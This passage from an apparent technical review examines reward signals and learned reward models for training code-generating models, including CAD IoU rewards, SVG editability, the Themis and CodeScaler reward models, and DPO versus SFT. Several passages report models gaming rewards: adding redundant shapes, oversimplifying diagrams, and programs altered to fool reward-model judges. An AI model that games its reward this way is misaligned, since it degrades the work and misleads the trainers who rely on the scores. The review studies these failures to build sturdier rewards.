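People ranked the finished system only slightly above the version without visual feedback, so most of its advantage over the other systems came from fine-tuning on programs with corrected descriptions. They also ranked Text2CAD above GPT-4o, but the automatic judge did not. About 74% of GPT-4o's programs produced no solid, which would explain the disagreement if the judge scored only programs that produced one.

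The team also trained a model for one round on pairs scored by people. It received a judge's score of 8.28 and produced 17.0% invalid programs, compared with 8.76 and 4.4% after one round on pairs scored by the vision model. Wang and colleagues suggest that people scored the pairs less consistently. But the evaluation also used a vision-language model, which may favor similar results to the one that scored the training pairs. The human ranking did not include the model trained on human scores, so it is unclear which training pairs would have led to results that people preferred.

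The judge received only one view of each part because models at the time handled multiple images poorly. A front view may not show whether a hole goes all the way through.

### A plate without its bolt holes

If the exact shape is known, a trainer can compare the generated solid with it directly. The usual reward is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two solids share divided by the total volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical solids and 0 for solids that do not overlap. *Ortho2CAD* (2026) uses IoU to train a model that reads engineering drawings, because many collections contain finished shapes but no programs to imitate.

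However, small features have little effect on IoU. If a plate measuring 100 by 100 by 10 millimetres should have four bolt holes, each 5 millimetres across, the holes account for only 785 of its 100,000 cubic millimetres. A plate without them still has an IoU of 0.992, even though it can't be bolted to anything. In *CADENA* (2026), a model trained with this reward reached average IoUs between 0.91 and 0.96 on three collections of parts. These averages show that the overall shapes are close, but a part can score that highly and still lack its holes.

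Newer rewards add other checks. *ReCAD* (2025) uses the lower of the IoU and the similarity between pictures of the two solids, so a part has to do well on both. *ConCAD* (2026) adds a reward for design constraints to the rewards for running and for IoU. A program that doesn't run can still earn some reward for valid design patterns, much as Ludii descriptions that didn't compile could earn credit from the grammar reward.

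### Making the sky purple

Even a perfect picture or solid does not show how easy its program is to change. To make the sky behind the moon purple, a designer has to change one colour in the outline program but two in the disc program, where a dark blue disc matching the old sky covers part of the moon. To make the moon thinner, the designer only has to move that disc to the left in the disc program, but needs new coordinates for the arcs in the outline program. Which program is easier to edit depends on what the user will want next, but a reward based on the picture is the same for both.

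Tracing tools such as VTracer are an extreme case. VTracer's pictures are about as accurate as those of the trained 7-billion-parameter model, but its programs are thousands of tokens longer and consist of unstructured curves that are hard to edit. A length reward discourages this, and several newer systems have needed one. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that its model added redundant shapes during reinforcement learning without improving the picture, so it also rewards efficient code. *IR4RL* (2026) instead compares the unfinished picture with the target at intermediate points in the program, which improved the pictures and made the programs considerably shorter.

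But short programs are not always easy to edit. The outline program for the moon has fewer characters than the disc program, though few people could adjust its arcs by hand. A model can also shorten a program by leaving out parts of the drawing. *GVR-Coder* (2026) found that a reward for tidy appearance may encourage oversimplified diagrams, since a diagram with fewer elements has fewer layout errors. It therefore also rewards programs for having about as many elements as the reference.

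Other projects make editing part of the task. *Back2Struct* produces separate objects that convert into an editable PowerPoint file, so a user can move a box without redrawing it. *PR-CAD* (2026) trains one model to both create and revise CAD programs, and reports that each skill improved the other. For *VectorGym*, a benchmark by Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), more than 20 annotators helped produce sketches, descriptions and edits for about 6,900 SVG images, at roughly $6.50 per image. One edit turns a pie chart into a bar chart. Training on all the benchmark's tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's editing score from 57.4 to 67.0 out of 100. A model judge gave these scores, and people tended to rate drawings more strictly than such judges did.

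The training reward for these edits compared only the finished pictures. A model could replace a tidy program with a tangle of curves and lose no reward if the new picture was right. A more direct reward for editability would make a typical change to the model's program, such as a new background colour, and check whether the rest of the picture stayed intact. The disc program would fail that test and the outline program would pass. A test that made the moon thinner would instead favour the disc program. Designers would therefore have to choose the test edits, since only they know which ones they usually make.

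## Learned preference models: do judgements carry over between languages and criteria?

A designer's preferences are hard to turn into tests, but a reward model could learn them from examples. Such examples are scarce for most DSLs, so it would help if a reward model trained on chat or on common programming languages could also judge programs in a language that has no preference pairs. Judgements may also not carry over between criteria, because a model that recognises correct programs may not recognise fast or readable ones.

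*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) studies both questions with a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. In each pair, one program is better on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. A reward model scores the two programs separately. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

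### Preferences from GitHub commits

Programming contests supply plenty of pairs for correctness and some for speed, but few for the other criteria. The team therefore looked for commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code, on the website GitHub. If a developer rewrote a file to make it more readable, the new version counts as the better one. The team collected such pairs in four steps:

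1. They searched openly licensed projects for commits that changed a single file, and sorted them by criterion with search terms such as "memory leak" and a trained classifier.
2. They kept commits that a project had merged and nobody had reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
3. Several language models rated each change, and the team dropped changes with a mixed or unclear purpose.
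4. A language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer.

This costs far less than hiring raters, and the original judgement comes from people who work on the code. But language models decided which changes counted as real improvements, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with those models.

### Good at correctness, weaker at speed

The table shows accuracy for two general reward models, one built for mathematics, and the smallest and largest of the models that Paul and colleagues trained:

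| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, general | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, general | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, mathematics | 79.9% | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 55.3% |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

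Athene was the most accurate existing model overall, at 81.2%, but more than half of the pairs concern correctness, so the average doesn't reflect its weakness on speed. Paul and colleagues call existing reward models "largely unusable" for criteria such as efficiency and security. This is fair for the mathematics model, which does little better than guessing, but too harsh for Athene, which is right about three times in four on memory, readability and security.

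Part of the Themis models' advantage probably comes from having trained on pairs collected by the same commit-mining procedure as the benchmark's commit pairs, although from other projects and earlier years. The benchmark also contains 128 readability pairs from another collection, which used the static analyser CodeQL to confirm each improvement. On those pairs, the largest Themis model scored 59.4% and a general model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.2%. The same Themis model scored 90.2% on the readability pairs from commits. With so few pairs, the gap between the two models could be chance, but the Themis model's 31-point drop is far too large for that. A team with its own idea of readable DSL code should therefore test a reward model on its own pairs before relying on it.

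### Telling the model which criterion to apply

The Themis models start from Qwen3 and have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained first on about 110,000 preference pairs that mostly concern general qualities such as helpfulness, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. About 127,000 of the program pairs came from commits. In another 55,000, a language model created the worse program by inserting a bug into a working one.

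Training on several criteria at once can produce contradictory labels. If one program is fast but tangled and another slow but plain, the first wins on speed and the second on readability, and no single pair of scores fits both verdicts. The team therefore put an instruction $p$ in front of the request to name the criterion. In training, 65% of the pairs came with an instruction for one criterion, 20% with a list of all of them and 15% with none. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the scores of the better and worse program, the loss for one pair is

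$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\;-\;\lambda \log p_\theta(y_w \mid p, x)\;+\;\mu\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second also trains the model to predict the text of the better program, which guards against overfitting. The third keeps the scores close to zero, because the first alone would let them drift. (The printed formula gives the third term the opposite sign, which would push the scores away from zero, so this is presumably a misprint.)

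The instructions helped only a little. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.8% when the instruction named the right criterion and 88.2% when it listed all of them, compared with 87.9% for a version trained without instructions.

Far more depended on which criteria the training pairs covered. The team also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one criterion at a time:

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
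|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
| All five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

Training on other criteria helped least with judging speed and readability. A model trained only on correctness picked the faster program 58.8% of the time. Paul and colleagues conclude that training on correctness carries over to the other criteria better than the reverse. The accuracies suggest the opposite, since models trained on correctness scored 59–76% on the other criteria, while models trained on the other criteria scored 70–79% on correctness. However, correctness may be easier to judge without special training.

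The correctness-only model also scored lower on readability (62.3%) than Skywork's general model (75.1%), which is the same size and also builds on Qwen3. Training on broad general preferences evidently prepared a model better for judging readability than training on many bugs did. This is useful for DSLs whose tools already check correctness.

### From Python and Java to other languages

To test transfer between languages, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of 50,000 pairs. Before a program runs, compilers for Java, C, C++, C# and Go check what type of value each variable holds (static typing). JavaScript, Python and Ruby check this while the program runs (dynamic typing).

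| Training pairs | Java | C | C++ | C# | Go | JavaScript | Python | Ruby | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 87% | 85% | 84% | 83% | 88% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 85.3% |
| Java only | 88% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 75% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 81.4% |
| Python only | 74% | 72% | 70% | 70% | 73% | 83% | 86% | 84% | 78.6% |

The averages count every pair equally, and 29% of the pairs are in Python, which raises the Python-only model's average. That model averages about 76% on the seven languages missing from its training pairs, and the Java-only model averages about 80% on the seven missing from its own. The model trained on all eight languages scores about 85% on the same pairs. Training on a single language therefore lowered the average by about ten points for Python and five for Java, although differences in the kinds of pairs available for each language may have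 contributed.

Paul and colleagues find that a model trained only on Python carries over better to dynamically typed languages, and one trained only on Java to statically typed ones. The Python-only model clearly fits this pattern, with 83–84% accuracy on JavaScript and Ruby and 70–74% on the statically typed languages. The Java-only model fits it only in comparison with the Python-only model. It was more accurate than the Python-only model on every statically typed language, but it was slightly more accurate on JavaScript and Python than on C, C++, C# or Go.

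### No DSL among the eight

The benchmark contains no DSL, and the "unseen" languages were unseen only in the code preference pairs. Qwen3 had already learned from a large amount of code in all eight languages, which Paul and colleagues suggest is one reason why accuracy varies so little between them. The experiments therefore support only the limited conclusion that preference pairs in one language help a model considerably in judging code in another if it already knows both. How well such a model would judge code in Structured Text, Ludii or a company's private language remains unknown.

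Judgements may not carry over to languages that the base model hardly knows. FORM is a language for large algebraic calculations in physics. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), none of the tested models, the largest with 756 billion parameters, wrote a valid FORM program without the documentation. A model that doesn't know a language's grammar has little basis for judging programs in it, although a model may be able to judge programs that it cannot write.

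The missing experiment would take fairly little work. In any DSL that has a checker, the checker can supply labelled pairs, such as two Ludii games of which only one can be won, and experts could add pairs for readability. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to distinguish useful transfer from guessing.

The closest evidence on less common languages comes from Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*. They trained one reward model for translation between 25 programming languages. They used fixed rules to convert the tests for Python problems into the other 24 languages, then ran candidate translations on these tests to produce about 717,000 preference pairs. During GRPO, the reward model scored new translations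 without running them, so training did not need 25 compilers and interpreters at every step.

Translations by a 9-billion-parameter model passed their tests 66.0% of the time after this training, up from 52.4%. The gains differed enormously between target languages:

| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perl | 9.2% | 67.8% |
| Ruby | 29.9% | 86.8% |
| Lua | 26.7% | 76.4% |
| Julia | 40.5% | 78.9% |
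| Clojure | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| OCaml | 32.0% | 35.1% |
| Ada | 14.1% | 15.8% |
| Racket | 29.5% | 27.0% |

Much of the improvement was in completing programs properly. In one Julia example, the original model left out most of the function and its closing `end`, while the trained model wrote the same algorithm in full. More than half of the additional successes correspond to a fall in compilation errors. Yuki and colleagues suggest that the small gains in Ada, OCaml, Clojure and Racket may be due to insufficient knowledge of those languages. If so, a learned reward would help least with the DSLs the model knows least about, which are the ones that most need help. The experiment does not test transfer to a new language, because all 25 languages were in the reward model's training data. Each result also comes from a single run.

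### A learned reward in place of test runs

Good tests take a lot of work to write, and Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, wanted to continue training on problems that have none. They first trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and ordinary tests on 24,000 contest problems, and saved the programs it wrote during training. A program that passed every test counted as better than one that failed any. This gave about 52,600 pairs, and the team added more in which the losing program solved a different problem. They then trained Skywork's general reward model further on all of these pairs.

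In the new training runs, the reward model scored only programs that parsed, and the rest earned 0. The formula $\ln(1+e^{z})$ turned the raw score $z$ into a positive reward, so every program that parsed earned more than one that did not. The average raw score was 10.9 for correct programs and 3.8 for wrong ones.

| Average over four benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 31.8% |
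| Reward from tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Reward from CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |
| Reward from the general Skywork model | 29.3% | 35.1% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the reward model's advantage over the tests it imitates to its finer scores, which still rank the attempts in a group where all of them fail. That ranking is only useful if it is mostly right. On programs from the contest training, CodeScaler preferred the correct program in 87.9% of pairs, and the program with the highest score in a group was correct about 80% of the time. These figures may be too high, since the reward model's training pairs came from the same kind of run on the same problems.

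The team then added 20,000 new problems without tests. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.6%, one point higher than without them. The paper's headline gain of 14.6 points compares this result with the model before any reinforcement learning. When the team used Skywork's reward model on the enlarged set, training collapsed, with answers becoming extremely long and scores falling sharply. Training with AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code, did not collapse, but the model being trained kept getting worse.

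To test other languages, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write eight programs per problem and let a reward model choose one:

| Language | Single attempt | Skywork's choice | CodeScaler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

They take this as evidence that CodeScaler has learned a notion of correctness that does not depend on the language. But Skywork's general model already achieved most of the gain, and CodeScaler's lead over it is at most about three of the benchmark's 164 problems in any language. On the Themis benchmark, the additional training barely changed accuracy on correctness (87.4% against 87.3%) and slightly lowered it on speed, readability and security.

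Judgement also carried over from code to prose. CodeScaler's new training pairs contained only code, but on RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, its accuracy rose from Skywork's 80.6% to 83.0% on chat and from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics.

A learned reward reduces the need for tests but does not remove it. The reward model was less useful in training when its pairs came from problems with automatically generated tests. For a DSL, someone still has to provide reliable tests for the first few thousand problems. The method is most attractive where programs can run but each run is slow, as with a simulated factory. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight finished programs, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that first generated and ran tests.

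### Programs altered to fool the judge

A reward model used in training also has to withstand reward hacking. Paul and colleagues tested this with pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had undergone changes known to mislead judges:

| Reward model | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 53.2% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 73.3% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
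| Themis, 8B | 72.0% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Themis, 32B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% |

Athene's accuracy fell from 87.7% on the ordinary correctness pairs to barely above chance. The largest Themis model fell from 94.3% to about 82%. The two tests also use different underlying problems, so the changes may not account for all of either drop.

In another experiment, each reward model ranked 40 programs for the same contest problem. Athene's scores had almost no correlation with the test results (between −0.06 and 0.13), while the largest Themis model's scores correlated at about 0.5. High accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's scores are fit for GRPO, which needs a sensible ranking of a whole group of similar attempts. CodeScaler and Skywork were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but CodeScaler's clear advantage on the altered pairs helps to explain why it worked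 better as a training reward.

### When fine-tuning is enough

Preference pairs can also train the code-writing model directly, through DPO, but if one program in each pair is known to be good, SFT on the good programs alone is simpler. *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing between them. SFT should be enough, and DPO may do harm, when a best answer exists and a tool can recognise it, as with correctness. SFT followed by DPO should do better when nobody knows the best answer, as with speed.

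Their argument rests on what each loss leaves open. Suppose a model can give three answers to a request, and the training data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second:

| Probability of | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

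DPO compares only the two answers in a pair, so its loss can reach zero even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. The model gets worse if the lost probability shifts to a third answer that is a wrong program, but it improves beyond its examples if that answer is a faster program than any in the data. In trials with small models, the probability of the preferred answers fell during DPO, even after SFT.

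Yin and colleagues call this shift exploration, but DPO uses no information about whether the third answer is good. The probability tends to move to the answer that was already most likely under the model. That program may be faster than the preferred one, but it may just as well be slower.

They tested the rule on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using Python problems from APPS. For speed, complexity and length, a tool measured many working programs for the same problem, and each training pair contained the best and the worst. The next table shows how many of the six models did better with each method. Security has its own benchmark. For the other criteria, the measure is the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five attempts was correct and met the criterion.

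| Criterion | SFT alone better | SFT then DPO better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checkable best answer* | | | |
| Correctness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No code smells (signs of poor structure) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *No checkable best answer* | | | |
| Speed | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Low complexity | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The results support the first half of the rule well, since adding DPO brought no consistent benefit on any of the first three criteria. The second half is not well supported, because SFT alone did better on complexity for five of the six models, and where adding DPO gave better results on speed, the difference was only one or two problems.

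The results look better for DPO among programs that pass their tests, where adding it raised the share of concise programs for all six models and the share of fast ones for five. DPO seems to strengthen the preference but make the model less likely to write a correct program. Yin and colleagues explain the result for complexity the same way.

The complexity measure looks doubtful. It counts the independent paths through a program, so every score should be at least 1, yet the preferred programs averaged 0.55. The tool probably gives 0 to code outside any function, which would reward a model for writing no functions. Ten professional engineers compared 355 of the generated programs with reference solutions, and their judgements of complexity agreed with the tool's scores in 94.6% of cases. But they judged the generated program simpler in 90.1% of cases, so always answering "simpler" would have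 agreed with them almost as often.

The team also combined the two losses in a single method, adaptive preference optimization (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an answer. It is small early in training, so SFT dominates at first, and DPO gains weight as the model becomes more confident. APO beat SFT followed by DPO in 14 of the 18 comparisons on speed, complexity and conciseness. On correctness, APO did worse than SFT alone for four models and matched it for two.

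Dupuis and colleagues' results for Qiskit do not fit the rule, since DPO improved correctness and SFT did not. This may be because their pairs contrasted the model's own successes and failures, whereas most programs in the APPS pairs came from people or much larger models and so contain few of the mistakes the model itself makes.

In the APPS results, all pairs except those for correctness and security contained only programs that passed their tests, yet DPO could still make correct answers less likely. Filtering the pairs with a checker does not prevent this, so a DSL team that wants more readable programs also has to run the checker on what the model writes after training.
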